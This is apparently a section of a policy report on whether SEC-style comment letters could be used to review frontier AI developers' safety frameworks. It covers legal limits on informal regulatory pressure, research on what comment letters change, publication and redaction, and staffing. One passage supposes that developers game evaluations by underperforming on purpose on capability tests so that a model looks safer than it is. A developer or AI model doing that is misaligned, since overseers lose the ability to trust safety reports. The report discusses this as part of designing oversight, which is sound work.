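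### What a staff comment counts for in law

SEC staff comments are not legally binding. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, said in 2018 that all staff statements were non-binding and created no enforceable rights or obligations. If the SEC sued a company that had rejected a comment, it would have to prove that the company broke a statute or rule, and the comment letter would not establish that. Courts now defer less even to agencies' formal views. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means.

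The same informality makes comments hard to challenge in court. Federal courts generally review only an agency's final decisions, and a comment letter just opens a discussion. A company that thinks a comment is legally wrong can argue with the staff, refuse to comply and wait to see if the SEC sues, or give in. If it gives in, no court rules on whether the comment was right.

A comment on a safety framework would probably have a similar status, although state courts would apply their own rules on when they can review an agency's action. California's Attorney General could not sue a developer merely for ignoring a recommendation to lower a threshold, and the developer would struggle to get a court to strike the recommendation down. One important difference is that SEC staff usually point to a disclosure rule that the company may have broken, while a reviewer who calls a threshold too high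 would often have no rule to cite.

### When a request becomes a threat

American constitutional law limits informal pressure, mainly where officials use it against speech. In the leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission could not ban or prosecute anything, but it sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer would usually visit to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles.

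The state argued that the commission only gave advice that distributors were free to ignore. The Supreme Court looked at how the scheme worked in practice and held it unconstitutional, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court left room for officials to consult a distributor privately if they genuinely meant to help it comply with a valid law. An SEC comment that cites a disclosure rule and asks for an explanation fits that description fairly well.

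*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) matters especially to New York because it concerned Maria Vullo, a former head of the Department of Financial Services, where the RAISE Act places the state's new AI office. In 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, her department was investigating insurance policies endorsed by the NRA, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that Vullo told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo also sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of dealing with such groups.

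The case was at an early stage, so the Supreme Court had to assume that the allegations were true. It held unanimously that, if so, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by coercing companies in order to punish or suppress the NRA's advocacy. Officials may criticise views they dislike and try to persuade others, but may not use their regulatory power to force the result they want. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, the Court considered the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the message mentioned adverse consequences, and whether the recipient took it as a threat. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages if the law was not clearly established when they acted.

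Most comments on a safety framework would raise less difficulty, because they concern what a company does. A reviewer who presses a developer to guard its model weights better is trying to change its security, even though the developer describes that security in a published document. The danger is greater when a reviewer objects to the words themselves. If a developer wrote in its framework that officials exaggerate the risk of AI-designed weapons, a reviewer who pressed it to delete the passage would be interfering with its opinion. Pressure to change how a model answers political questions would be riskier still, though how far the First Amendment protects a model's outputs is contested.

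Because New York's office can also fine developers, they may read even a mild, technically sound letter as a threat. An official who offered to overlook a late disclosure statement if the developer rewrote a passage on risk would be repeating the kind of bargain alleged in *Vullo*. It would be much safer for the office to keep comments separate from penalties, give the reason for each comment in writing and say plainly that the developer may decline a recommendation.

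### Forcing a company to explain itself

Requiring companies to answer raises a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to give factual and uncontroversial information about their products, but much stricter about rules that require a company to give its opinion on a disputed subject.

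*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a transparency law can cross that line. California required large social media companies to tell the Attorney General whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how they moderated such posts. The state regarded this as a request for facts about existing policies. The federal appeals court for the western states held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they made companies express views on controversial questions, and because California could have pursued transparency with a narrower law. California later settled and agreed not to enforce them.

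A developer could make a similar argument against a compulsory reply to comments. It can reply with facts when asked which tests it ran, on which version of a model and with what results, but it has to give a judgement when asked why it considers a certain risk acceptable. A reviewer assessing adequacy most needs to ask about that judgement, and a rule forcing the developer to answer in public would be the design most vulnerable to this argument.

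The state would have better arguments than it had against X. The catastrophic harms that SB 53 covers are much easier to define than misinformation, and preventing them is a stronger reason to demand information than curiosity about moderation policies. A court might still ask why the state needed a public answer when a confidential one would let its experts examine the risk. Making replies voluntary would remove most of this problem, but also much of the leverage. A reviewer could publish its question and record that the developer had declined to answer, without forcing the developer to say anything.

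### Is informal pressure legitimate?

The law professor Tim Wu, in *Agency Threats* (2011), defended informal pressure as a way to govern industries in which technology or business models are changing quickly. An agency that makes a rule too early may lock in a mistake, but if it waits, harmful practices may become entrenched. Warning letters and public statements about what it might do let the agency influence companies while it is still learning, and it can drop a warning more easily than repeal a rule. Wu wanted this approach to be temporary and expected agencies to turn to formal procedures as the facts became clearer.

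Jerry Brito, a lawyer who writes on technology policy, replied in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that threats let agencies avoid the procedures that restrain them, such as public consultation before a rule and court review afterwards. Companies have to guess what officials want, and those that give in never find out whether the agency had the power to insist. Brito thought uncertainty weakened the case for threats, since an agency that knows too little to write a sound rule may also know too little to tell companies how to behave.

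Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions well. A rule that set the correct danger threshold today could be obsolete within a year, and a reviewer could revise a comment much faster than an agency could revise the rule. SEC practice also addresses some of Brito's concerns, because staff put their comments in writing, usually tie them to existing rules and eventually publish them. The practice does less to address the lack of an independent judge.

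Brito's objection is strongest when no rule supports a comment but the reviewer can penalize a developer for refusing it. A reviewer who said that a threshold was too high, and could then delay the model, would be setting policy without making a rule. If the developer can refuse without penalty, the objection is much weaker, but Wu's defence is somewhat weaker too, because a threat works only if the agency can act when companies ignore it. New York's AI office could credibly warn developers that it will consider new reporting requirements if their answers are poor, but it could not credibly threaten to impose its own threshold, because the RAISE Act leaves that choice to the developer.

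## What comment letters change

The SEC decided in 2004 to publish its comment letters, and the archive lets researchers compare companies before and after staff wrote to them. *The SEC Filing Review Process: A Survey and Future Research Opportunities* (Cunningham and Leidner, 2022) covers 80 published and unpublished papers and finds significant gaps in the research. Li's newer review, *Determinants and Consequences of SEC Comment Letters*, concludes that letters can improve financial reporting and narrow the gap between what a company knows and what its investors know. It also lists unintended effects, including more insider trading and higher audit fees.

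Companies seem to change their filings after receiving a comment letter. There is less evidence that they also change how they run the business, and it is more mixed. One study suggests that some companies move a problem to where SEC staff don't look.

### Changes in the recipient's filings

An amended filing is the clearest sign that a comment letter had an effect. In *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, Johnston and Petacchi (2017) found that more than 17% of the cases in their sample led to an immediate amendment, often to the financial statements or their notes. In the other cases, investors saw any change only in later reports.

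Johnston and Petacchi also tested whether investors were better informed afterwards. They looked at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Part of that gap protects dealers against trading with someone who knows more than they do, and this part shrank once staff had resolved their comments. Share prices also responded more strongly to earnings news, which suggests that investors found the figures more informative. Johnston and Petacchi found no sign that the companies had started volunteering more information, which removes one rival explanation for these changes. The changes could still have happened without the letters, because staff are likely to write when a company's reporting is unusually unclear, and a more normal year often follows an unusual one.

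Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson (2017) studied the wording of filings. *The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2015), a study of earnings manipulation, reports that they found improvements in line with the aims of the review, which were associated with better-informed investors and a lower risk of lawsuits. Bozanic and colleagues also found that more than half of reviews led to a letter in most of the years they studied. Only about a quarter did in fiscal 2024, so much of this research describes a period when reviews led to letters more often than they do now. Publication may matter too, since *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency* (Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, 2019) found that letters had only a weak effect before the SEC made them public.

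Staff questioned Nvidia's use of a non-GAAP measure, a profit figure calculated outside standard accounting rules. *SEC Comment Letters on Firms' Use of Non-GAAP Measures* (Jo and Yang, 2020) found that companies that received comments on these measures were more likely than other reviewed companies to drop them from later filings, and that those that kept them gave more justification. The comparison is better than most because staff had reviewed both groups. But the companies that drew these comments tended to have poor official results and to emphasise the non-GAAP figures, so some may have dropped them because their official results recovered.

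Other studies, including Li and Liu (2017) and Lowry, Michaely and Volkova (2020), examine the letters that staff send before a company first lists its shares. These letters are a weaker guide to comment without a veto, because a company might revise its prospectus more to avoid delay than because staff asked a good question. A change in the offering price is even harder to interpret, because the company's banks are learning what investors will pay during the review.

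### Companies that received no letter

A regulator with a small staff would get more from each letter if companies that didn't receive it also acted on it. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, looked for this in risk factors, the part of an annual report where a company lists what could go wrong. They used cosine similarity to measure how much companies changed this text from one year to the next. The method counts the words in each text and scores how alike the counts are, from 0 if the texts share no words to 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

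Companies that had received no letter changed their risk factor disclosures more if SEC staff had commented on the disclosures of the industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry. Because more change may not be an improvement, Brown and colleagues also measured the text that remained after removing language common to the industry or to companies generally. After staff commented on the industry leader, companies without letters wrote more company-specific text. The added detail made staff less likely to comment on their next filings.

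The main weakness is that staff and companies may have been reacting to the same event. If a new law threatens a whole industry, staff will probably ask the industry leader about it, and its rivals will rewrite their risk factors anyway. Other researchers have also found that staff are less likely to comment on risk factors written in standard language, so a company has some reason to copy its rivals just to avoid a letter.

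Auditors can also spread the staff's views. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters through Audit Firms* (Bills, Cating and colleagues, 2025) examines goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. A company must write goodwill down if the purchase turns out to be worth less than it paid. Companies that probably needed a write-down but had received no comment about it were more likely to take one if their audit firm had seen staff raise goodwill with other clients. A write-down changes the accounts as well as the text and usually makes the company look worse, so it is harder to dismiss as cosmetic.

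Spillover could work quickly among AI developers, because there are only a handful of large ones and each would probably read every letter the others received. But there is also less to gain from spillover in a small industry, because a reviewer could write to every large developer directly.

### Executive pay

Research on executive pay bears more directly on conduct. The SEC adopted new rules on pay disclosure in 2006, and staff then reviewed how 350 companies had applied them. In *Staff Observations in the Review of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2007), they asked for a sharper focus on how and why a company arrives at particular pay decisions, but did not ask anyone to pay executives less. In 2009 a deputy director of the division said that the SEC's role was "not to regulate how companies compensate their executives".

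Robinson, Xue and Yu (2011), in *Determinants of Disclosure Noncompliance and the Effect of the SEC Review*, used the SEC staff's critiques to measure how defective each company's disclosure was. Companies with more defects tended to have more excess chief executive pay, meaning pay above what would be expected for the position. They had also received more press criticism of that pay in the previous year. The researchers found no support for the more innocent explanation that companies were protecting commercially sensitive information.

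They then checked whether excess pay fell in the year after the SEC published its criticisms, and found no link between a fall and the number of defects staff had identified. The companies did improve their disclosures, according to a summary of the study in *The Effects of SEC Comment Letters on Compensation Contract Efficiency* (Geoffroy, Hamm and Schmidt, 2023). One year may have been too short to see a change in pay, though, and Geoffroy and colleagues note that a 2022 study did find a fall in excess pay after letters that identified more defects.

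Geoffroy and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 25,552 company-years, covering letters from 2005 to 2020. In about 10% of these, the company received at least one letter on pay. After a letter, chief executives received less in shares, options and other incentive awards, while the rest of their pay did not change. The awards also followed performance more closely, but only at companies that were performing poorly. If a company pays for performance and not for luck, awards should rise with its own share returns and, for a given return, be lower when its competitors do well. Both relationships grew stronger at the poorly performing companies after a letter.

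So a comment about disclosure may change conduct even when staff have no such aim. Geoffroy and colleagues think this happens because better information helps shareholders put pressure on the board. As evidence, they found that pay became more closely tied to performance at companies with more bad press, and at those whose letters more people had downloaded. But bad press can lead a board to change its pay policy even without an SEC letter, so these results don't prove that the letters were responsible.

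The explanation also suggests a limit in applying this approach to AI. Shareholders can vote on pay, and excess pay costs them money, but the people whom a dangerous AI model might harm are mostly not its developer's shareholders and have no vote. Evidence from China also suggests that surrounding institutions matter. *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws in Weak Institutional Environments*, which examines Chinese regulators' comment letters, concludes that public enforcement does not achieve its aims where those institutions are weak.

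### Moving the manipulation elsewhere

Companies might also respond to a letter by fixing what staff asked about and doing something similar in a way that is harder to see. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this happens with earnings management, the practice of adjusting reported profit, usually to reach a target.

A company can manage earnings through its accounts, for example by setting aside too much money for future costs in a good year and releasing the surplus in a bad one. Researchers call this accrual-based earnings management because it uses accruals, the entries that make reported profit differ from cash received and paid.

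A company can also manage earnings by changing how it runs the business, which is called real earnings management. If it delays research or advertising until January, this year's costs fall. If it makes more goods than it needs, it spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and reports a higher profit on those it sells. Real earnings management is harder to detect than manipulated accruals, and it breaks no disclosure rule if the company reports the results properly. SEC staff often question accruals, but they do not judge whether a company was wise to postpone a research project.

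#### What the researchers did

Cunningham and colleagues used data on American companies from 2004 to 2013, excluding financial companies and regulated industries. To isolate the effect of one letter, they counted a company as a recipient only if it received no other letter in the two years before or after. They then looked at its behaviour in the two years following the letter.

Nobody can observe earnings management directly, so the researchers estimated it. They predicted each company's accruals from figures such as its sales growth, fixed assets and cash flow, and treated the unexplained part as a sign of manipulation. For real earnings management, they made similar predictions of operating cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, such as research and advertising. They combined the unexplained parts into one score, with a higher score meaning more activity that raised reported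 profit.

They first compared recipients with all other company-years in the sample, adjusting for characteristics such as size and financial health. They then paired each recipient with a company of similar size that had received no letter during the same five years, and tested whether the recipient's scores changed more than the other company's. The table gives the difference associated with a letter. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least that large if letters had no effect.

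| Comparison | Accrual-based | Real |
|---|---|---|
| All companies (9,173 company-years) | −0.006 (p = 0.017) | +0.101 (p < 0.001) |
| Pairs of similar size (4,479 company-years) | −0.022 (p = 0.079) | +0.156 (p = 0.089) |

After receiving a comment letter, companies did less accrual-based earnings management and more real earnings management. The effects are modest. In the larger sample, accruals fell by about 0.6% of a company's assets, or a twentieth of a standard deviation, and real earnings management rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimates from the pairs are larger but less certain, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level.

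In the published 2020 version, Cunningham and colleagues matched companies by their estimated likelihood of receiving a letter and found the same pattern. They found no significant change in the total of the two kinds. This fits the idea that companies replaced one with the other, though it doesn't prove that the total stayed the same. The shift towards real management was weaker at companies with many institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, perhaps because these investors watch spending more closely.

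#### Which letters had an effect

The effect of a letter depended on who reviewed the filing and what the comments covered. *An Examination of Changes in Earnings Management after Receiving SEC Comment Letters* (2016), a summary of the same researchers' work, separates letters by whether an SEC accountant or lawyer carried out the review. It reports a significant change only when an accountant did the review and made at least one comment about accounting. Letters from lawyers had no detectable effect on either kind of earnings management, and neither did letters that dealt only with other subjects, such as risk factors. The 2020 version reports an effect only for comments on estimates and accruals, not for comments on how a company classified an item.

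A general sense of being watched therefore seems to have done little. Companies responded to specific questions from someone who understood the subject, and they cut back on what the questions covered. The precise questions that reduced one kind of manipulation also seem to have encouraged the other, which is mixed news for a regulator.

The largest doubt is whether the scores measure manipulation. An unexplained fall in research spending may be manipulation, but it may also mean that a project failed or the company needed cash. If companies that receive letters are more likely to be in trouble, some of the apparent switch could be ordinary cost-cutting.

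### Why cause is hard to establish

That doubt is part of a wider problem, which is that staff do not choose companies at random. The SEC says staff may comment where they believe a company can significantly improve its compliance. Companies that receive letters are more likely to have low profits, complicated businesses, small audit firms and weak governance. Any of these could affect how a company behaves later, whether or not it gets a letter.

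Recipients of comment letters in *The Switch Up* already differed from the companies paired with them. Before the two years in which Cunningham and colleagues looked for an effect, recipients scored 0.342 higher on real earnings management, more than twice the later increase of 0.156. Comparing changes within pairs removes this gap if it would have stayed constant without the letter. If the gap was already growing, the comparison would wrongly include some of that growth in the letter's estimated effect.

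Staff also use information that researchers may not have thought to include. *Relative Risk Revisions and SEC Scrutiny*, a doctoral dissertation, finds that staff learn from share prices which companies to question about their risk factors, and that the price changes they respond to are associated with poor results later. *You Are Being Targeted* (Campbell, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that staff also pick companies through their links to earlier recipients of letters, such as a shared director or auditor. This also complicates the research on spillover, because a company that rewrites its report after its auditor's other client receives a letter may have learned from the letter or correctly guessed that it was next.

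Outsiders also generally can't tell when staff have reviewed a company and sent no letter, so the companies without letters include some whose filings staff read and found acceptable and others whose filings staff did not read. All of these companies know that staff will review them at least once every three years, which may already restrain them. If so, comparing companies with and without letters would understate the effect of the whole system, even if it measured the effect of a single letter correctly.

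The SEC could settle much of this by choosing some of its additional reviews at random and recording the results, including reviews that ended without comment. The current evidence suggests that specific comments probably change specific disclosures and accounting choices, but it is more tentative on pay and real earnings management.

### Better documents and safer conduct

Most of these studies measured text, accounts or the reactions of investors. An AI regulator would care about the text of a safety framework mainly as a way to make the developer behave more safely, such as by finding dangerous capabilities before release, guarding its model weights and holding back a model that it could not make safe. None of the research on comment letters measures behavior of this kind.

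SEC comments on pay and tax are among the closest parallels. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Kubick, Lynch, Mayberry and Omer that found companies avoided less tax after receiving comments on their tax disclosures. In both cases, someone outside the SEC had a strong interest in the information and the power to act on it. Shareholders could press for different pay, and the tax authorities could read the letters too. Comments on a safety framework would also need readers with that interest and power.

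Changing the wording of a safety framework can bind the developer in a way that changing most of an annual report can't, because a framework contains promises and an annual report largely describes what a company has done. If a developer responded to a comment by adding a promise to test its models every three months, California's Attorney General could enforce it. The developer might therefore prefer to explain its testing in a letter and leave the framework alone.

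Substitution would be harder to deal with. Suppose a reviewer kept asking how a developer tests its models before public release. The developer could publish an excellent testing plan while letting its own staff use a more capable model for months before anyone tested it. It could also run every test on its list but put less effort into drawing out the model's full abilities, so that the model looked safer than it was. Either way, the framework would read better. The SEC research doesn't show that AI developers would do this, but a reviewer who looked only at frameworks couldn't tell if they did.

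The reviewer would have to compare the documents with other evidence, such as incident reports, the audits that Illinois requires and the results outsiders get when they repeat a developer's tests. There are too few large developers for the statistical methods that researchers use on thousands of companies. But a regulator could raise subjects in a random order, asking one developer first about the security of its weights and another first about internal use. It could then check whether each developer improved first on the subject it was asked about, and whether its practices got worse on the others.

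## When comment letters are published

Several of the effects researchers have found depend on outsiders reading the letters, and until 2004 very few outsiders saw any. A company can learn from a rival's comment letter only if the letter is available to it, and shareholders can't press a board about a letter they don't know about.

### From private letters to a public archive

Before then, anyone who wanted a comment letter had to request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law on access to government records, and the SEC released it only after the review had ended. Some subscription services obtained letters this way and passed them on to their customers, as the law firm WilmerHale (2004) explained. Professional investors could therefore study the staff's questions, while most small shareholders probably didn't know the letters existed.

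In June 2004 staff announced that they would publish the letters and replies on EDGAR. The SEC (2004) explained that it was releasing more and more letters under FOIA, but only to people who asked, and that it wanted a broader audience to have them for free. The policy covered reviews of filings made after 1 August 2004. Staff began releasing the letters on 12 May 2005, starting with those on some of the oldest eligible filings (SEC, 2005).

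At first, staff waited at least 45 days after a review ended before publishing the letters. They now wait at least 20 business days after they finish reviewing a periodic report or declare a registration statement effective, and they have no deadline for publishing. *SEC Comment Letters and Insider Sales* (Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans, 2014) dates the change to January 2012.

Publication also led staff to standardise what they wrote. Before 2004, they could ask a company to acknowledge in writing that it could not use staff comments as a defence in a lawsuit. From 2004 until 2016, they asked every reviewed company for this acknowledgement, and the SEC told readers not to take the request as a sign of an investigation. If staff had asked only some companies, readers would probably have assumed those companies were under investigation. An AI reviewer would have a similar problem if it asked only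 one developer about stolen model weights, because readers of the letter would suspect a theft.

Staff publish letters much faster when a registration statement is so deficient that they put off reviewing it. They release the letter explaining this within 10 calendar days of sending it. SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018) explains that the purpose is to make clear that staff do not consider the filing "minimally compliant". Investors get this warning while the company is still trying to sell its shares. A reviewer of safety frameworks could do the same when a framework omits a required subject entirely, since the developer would have little to explain and the public would have good reason to know.

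### What a company can keep back

A company can ask the SEC to keep parts of its reply confidential under Rule 83. It prepares a redacted version and a complete one marked as confidential, and staff publish only the redacted version. Anyone who wants the rest must file a FOIA request, and the SEC generally rules on the company's claim only when someone does. Staff may question redactions that are plainly too broad, but if they don't and nobody files a FOIA request, the company may never have to justify them.

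Rule 83 can also protect a whole document for a limited time. SpaceX made a Rule 83 request on the cover of the first draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it submitted on 30 March 2026. Anyone can now read that draft, because a company going public must release its drafts before it starts marketing the shares.

### Effects on companies and staff

Duro and colleagues used the 2004 decision to separate the effect of a letter from the effect of publishing it. They studied reviews from 1998 to 2013, before and after the change, according to the legal blog freewritings.law (2019). Like Johnston and Petacchi, they measured how share prices responded to quarterly earnings announcements after a review. The letters had little effect while they were private, but appeared to work once the public could read them. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates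 securities regulators in the EU, cited the study in 2017 to encourage regulators to tell markets about their enforcement work.

The timing makes this result less certain. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was changing financial reporting in the same years, and from late 2004 large companies needed auditors to check their internal controls. That might have made all companies' figures more informative, though it would not explain why a company's figures improved specifically after it received a letter. The Act also made the SEC review companies more regularly, so the companies that received letters after 2004 may have differed from those that received them before.

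Publication also let outsiders judge the staff. *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* (2024) found that after the change, SEC staff reviewed more filings, read more documents for each filing and finished sooner. The filings they reviewed became more likely to draw a comment letter and less likely to need a later restatement. The paper gives several reasons why effort might not have risen. For example, staff already knew that anyone could obtain their letters under FOIA, and research on consumer markets had found that publishing inspection results can make inspectors more lenient, because they want to avoid confrontation.

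Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* (2021) describes similar findings by Amy Hutton, Susan Shu and Xin Zheng. After the SEC began publishing comment letters, staff sent more of them and were better at targeting companies with questionable accounting, and shareholders brought better-founded lawsuits.

Some of the extra work would have happened anyway, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had just introduced the three-year review requirement. *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators’ Effort* offers some evidence against this explanation, since effort rose most where a letter was likely to attract public attention. But the Act also required staff to consider a company's market value when choosing whom to review, and large companies attract the most attention. Publication probably made staff more diligent, but it is hard to say by how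 much.

The drawbacks are harder to measure. Companies write their replies knowing that the public will read them, so staff may learn less than they would in private. Companies can also copy wording that satisfied staff in someone else's review, whether or not it suits their own business. Researchers could test whether publication made companies more guarded by comparing later replies with those from before 2004, which they can request under FOIA. Companies can give staff sensitive facts confidentially under Rule 83, so publication may mainly discourage candid opinions and admissions of doubt. That would matter more in AI safety, where a reviewer would often want to know how unsure a developer is about its own tests.

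Disclosure can also tip off wrongdoers, according to IESE Business School, where two members of Duro's team work. In financial reporting, a company might learn which tricks SEC staff have noticed. With AI, a published question about a weak safeguard could show an attacker where to try first.

### Insider sales before release

While a letter remains unpublished, the company's executives know what staff asked and investors don't. In *SEC Comment Letters and Insider Sales*, Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans (2016) tested whether insiders took advantage of this. According to Posner, a writer on securities law, they looked at letters about annual reports filed from 2006 to 2012 and concentrated on the roughly 20% that dealt with revenue recognition, the rules on when a company may count a sale. A mistake there can change a company's reported growth, which matters to investors.

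Insiders traded significantly more than usual before these letters came out. At companies with high short positions, where many investors were betting that the share price would fall, insider trading was three times its normal level. Share prices fell slightly on the day of release, then fell another 1% to 5% over the next 50 days. This later decline was larger where insiders had sold more before the release.

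This pattern suggests insiders benefited from knowing about the letters, but it does not prove that the letters caused the sales. An executive who could see revenue weakening might have sold anyway, and SEC staff might have written because they had noticed the same weakness. The slow fall in prices also suggests many investors either missed the letters or took weeks to understand them, even though anyone could read them for free. A reviewer of safety frameworks shouldn't assume people will notice a technical letter just because it is published, and a short summary in plain language would help.

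Longer waits give insiders more time to trade. Jenkins (2026), in *Do Delayed Staff Comment Letter Releases Enhance Insider Trading Risks?*, reports that the backlog from the 2025 shutdown has contributed to growing delays. He quotes Olga Usvyatsky, who analyses company disclosures, warning that letters could become "historical artifacts rather than a timely alert". Jenkins suggests that companies should watch more closely for trades by people who know what is in unreleased letters.

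Even without a backlog, the SEC's timetable would be slow for AI. A review takes 48 days on average, and the SEC then waits 20 business days to publish the letters, so the public reads the first question about eleven weeks after staff sent it. A developer could release a new model in that time. A regulator reviewing AI safety frameworks could publish its questions sooner, perhaps once the developer has had a few weeks to reply, but it would then sometimes publish a criticism that the developer was about to answer convincingly.

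Publishing comment letters promptly matters more now that some frontier developers have public shareholders. If a regulator privately told a listed developer that its framework had a serious gap, employees who knew about the letter could sell their shares before other investors found out.

### The letters to SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, which it bought at a valuation of $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. In May 2026 SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds, urged the SEC to check the accuracy of SpaceX's financial disclosures. The group could not know what SEC staff had already asked, because the staff's comment letters were still confidential.

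SpaceX went public on 12 June, and staff released the letters on 13 July. If the registration statement took effect the day before trading began, as is usual, 13 July was the first day the 20-day rule allowed. Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), in *Post-mortem*, count four rounds of comments, with 56 in the first letter. In a sample of 50 recent IPOs, Deloitte found an average of 22 first-round comments and a maximum of 45. Other large or complex companies have received about as many as SpaceX or more, including Coinbase with 55 in 2020 and Alibaba with 86 in 2014.

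Before the release, Usvyatsky and McKenna had tried to work out what staff were asking by comparing SpaceX's confidential first draft, by then public, with its later registration statement. The letters confirmed that staff had commented on several subjects where the two had noticed changes, including the number of monthly users, risk factors, shareholders' rights and tax. But the method could not detect comments that led to no change, and only the letters show what those were and how the company answered them.

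Usvyatsky and McKenna also discuss two matters of interest to investors, namely whether SpaceX should have given more detail about its AI business and how much it volunteered about an agreement with Anthropic. They don't single out any dangers that xAI's models might pose to the public, but the first letter alone contained 56 comments, so staff may have raised such a danger as a risk to the business.

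Anthropic's letters may be more revealing on this point. The company confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on 1 June 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced that day, and went public on 19 November. If the SEC declared the statement effective on 18 November, the letters should not appear before 17 December, the twentieth business day after that. They could easily appear later, since the software company Figma went public on 31 July 2025 and staff released its letters on 25 September. At that pace, Anthropic's would appear in mid-January 2027.

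Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, so an investor might reasonably want to know what supports its claims. SEC staff could have asked how the company tests its models, or whether its Responsible Scaling Policy might delay a profitable release. Such questions would show that investor protection already gives a federal reviewer some reason to read a safety framework. If the letters contain no such questions, that would be modest evidence that safety frameworks need a different reviewer, although staff may have found Anthropic's disclosures clear enough.

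Other owners of frontier developers, such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, have been listed for years, so SEC staff review their annual reports too.

### What should stay secret in letters about AI safety

A leaked accounting reply may cost a company money, but a leaked reply explaining how a model helped testers past a difficult step in making a pathogen could help someone make one. Withholding everything about biological tests, though, would hide the subject where the public most needs a check, so a reviewer would have to separate the details from the conclusions. The table suggests how a reviewer might do this.

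| Subject | Usually safe to publish | Usually worth withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | The kind of attacker the developer plans for; whether outsiders have tested the defences | Network layouts and specific weaknesses |
| Biological and chemical tests | The danger threshold, the type of test, the testers' qualifications and the overall result | The tasks, the model's answers and the steps where it helped most |
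| Ways around a model's safeguards | How serious the problem was and how long the developer took to fix it | The method, at least until the developer has fixed it |
| Test questions | What the test measures | The questions, because a developer could train its model on them |

Some of these secrets become safe to publish over time. A developer can safely describe many security flaws after fixing them, while instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. Each redaction could therefore have a date on which the reviewer must reconsider it. SpaceX's draft shows that temporary confidentiality can work, although in that case the law set in advance when it would end.

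The reviewer would also need to be careful about what its own letters disclose. SEC staff can usually publish a question in full because the sensitive facts are in the company's answer. But asking an AI developer why it left a particular server unprotected would itself reveal the weakness. The reviewer could put such questions in a confidential annex and say in the public letter that it had asked further questions about security.

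### Who should decide

Under Rule 83, the company marks the information it wants kept confidential, and the SEC can disagree. This makes sense for trade secrets, because the company knows best what would help its competitors and suffers the loss if they find out. It also has an incentive to claim too much, so someone else needs the final say. SB 53 gives California developers more freedom, since they redact their own frameworks and no agency approves the redactions. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would also have developers publish both the findings about them and their own replies.

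Hazardous biological findings are different because most of the harm from publication would fall on the public. A developer might call an embarrassing result hazardous to hide it, or publish a dangerous one without recognising the danger. The reviewer could also miss the danger, especially if it is a state office with few biologists. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to propose redactions and the reviewer to decide most of them, with government specialists in biological weapons able to withhold a passage that both were willing to publish. The reviewer should give a general reason for every redaction, so that readers can at least see whether a developer is claiming secrecy unusually often.

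Any such arrangement would also have to withstand public records requests. FOIA protects trade secrets and properly classified information but has no general exemption for facts that are dangerous to publish. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy wanted to withhold maps showing how far an explosion at one of its munitions depots might reach. The Supreme Court held that the exemption the Navy relied on covered only personnel matters, and noted that Congress could pass a law to protect the information.

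States have their own public records laws. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports and internal-use risk summaries from California's law, but the exemption doesn't explicitly cover correspondence about frameworks. A state that wants its officials to ask detailed questions about weapons tests would do well to protect the answers by statute before they send the first letter.

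## The staff time that review takes

Staff have to read documents, write to companies about them and decide what to redact. The SEC covers more than 7,400 companies with fewer than 300 reviewers and support staff, so a regulator questioning only about ten AI developers could be very small. It would have more trouble finding the right people than paying them.

### The SEC's staff and output

Corporation Finance had 429 employees at the end of fiscal 2024 and lost 58 of them, about 14%, over the following year, according to *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most left through voluntary departure programmes, which the government was using to shrink the federal workforce. The SEC planned for the equivalent of 369 full-time employees in the division in fiscal 2026, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025).

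Many of these people do other work, such as writing rules and advising companies on them. The review programme itself had 299 employees in February 2025, and the SEC Office of Inspector General reported that 27 had left or agreed to leave by that August. More could leave, since over a third of its managers and staff were eligible for retirement or early retirement.

Staff completed about 10,000 reviews of annual reports and deal filings over fiscal 2023 and 2024, or roughly 17 per employee each year. If each employee worked 1,600 hours a year, each review took about 95 hours of staff time. Reading and writing must account for less than that, because the 95 hours also include management, support work and the screening of deal filings that staff decided not to review.

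The number of letters is less certain. Deloitte found that about a quarter of annual report reviews led to a letter in fiscal 2024, which implies that around 850 companies received one. At an average of 1.4 letters per review, staff would have sent them about 1,200 letters. Deloitte suggests that staff may keep the average low partly by phoning companies to help close a review, so the letter count leaves out some of the work.

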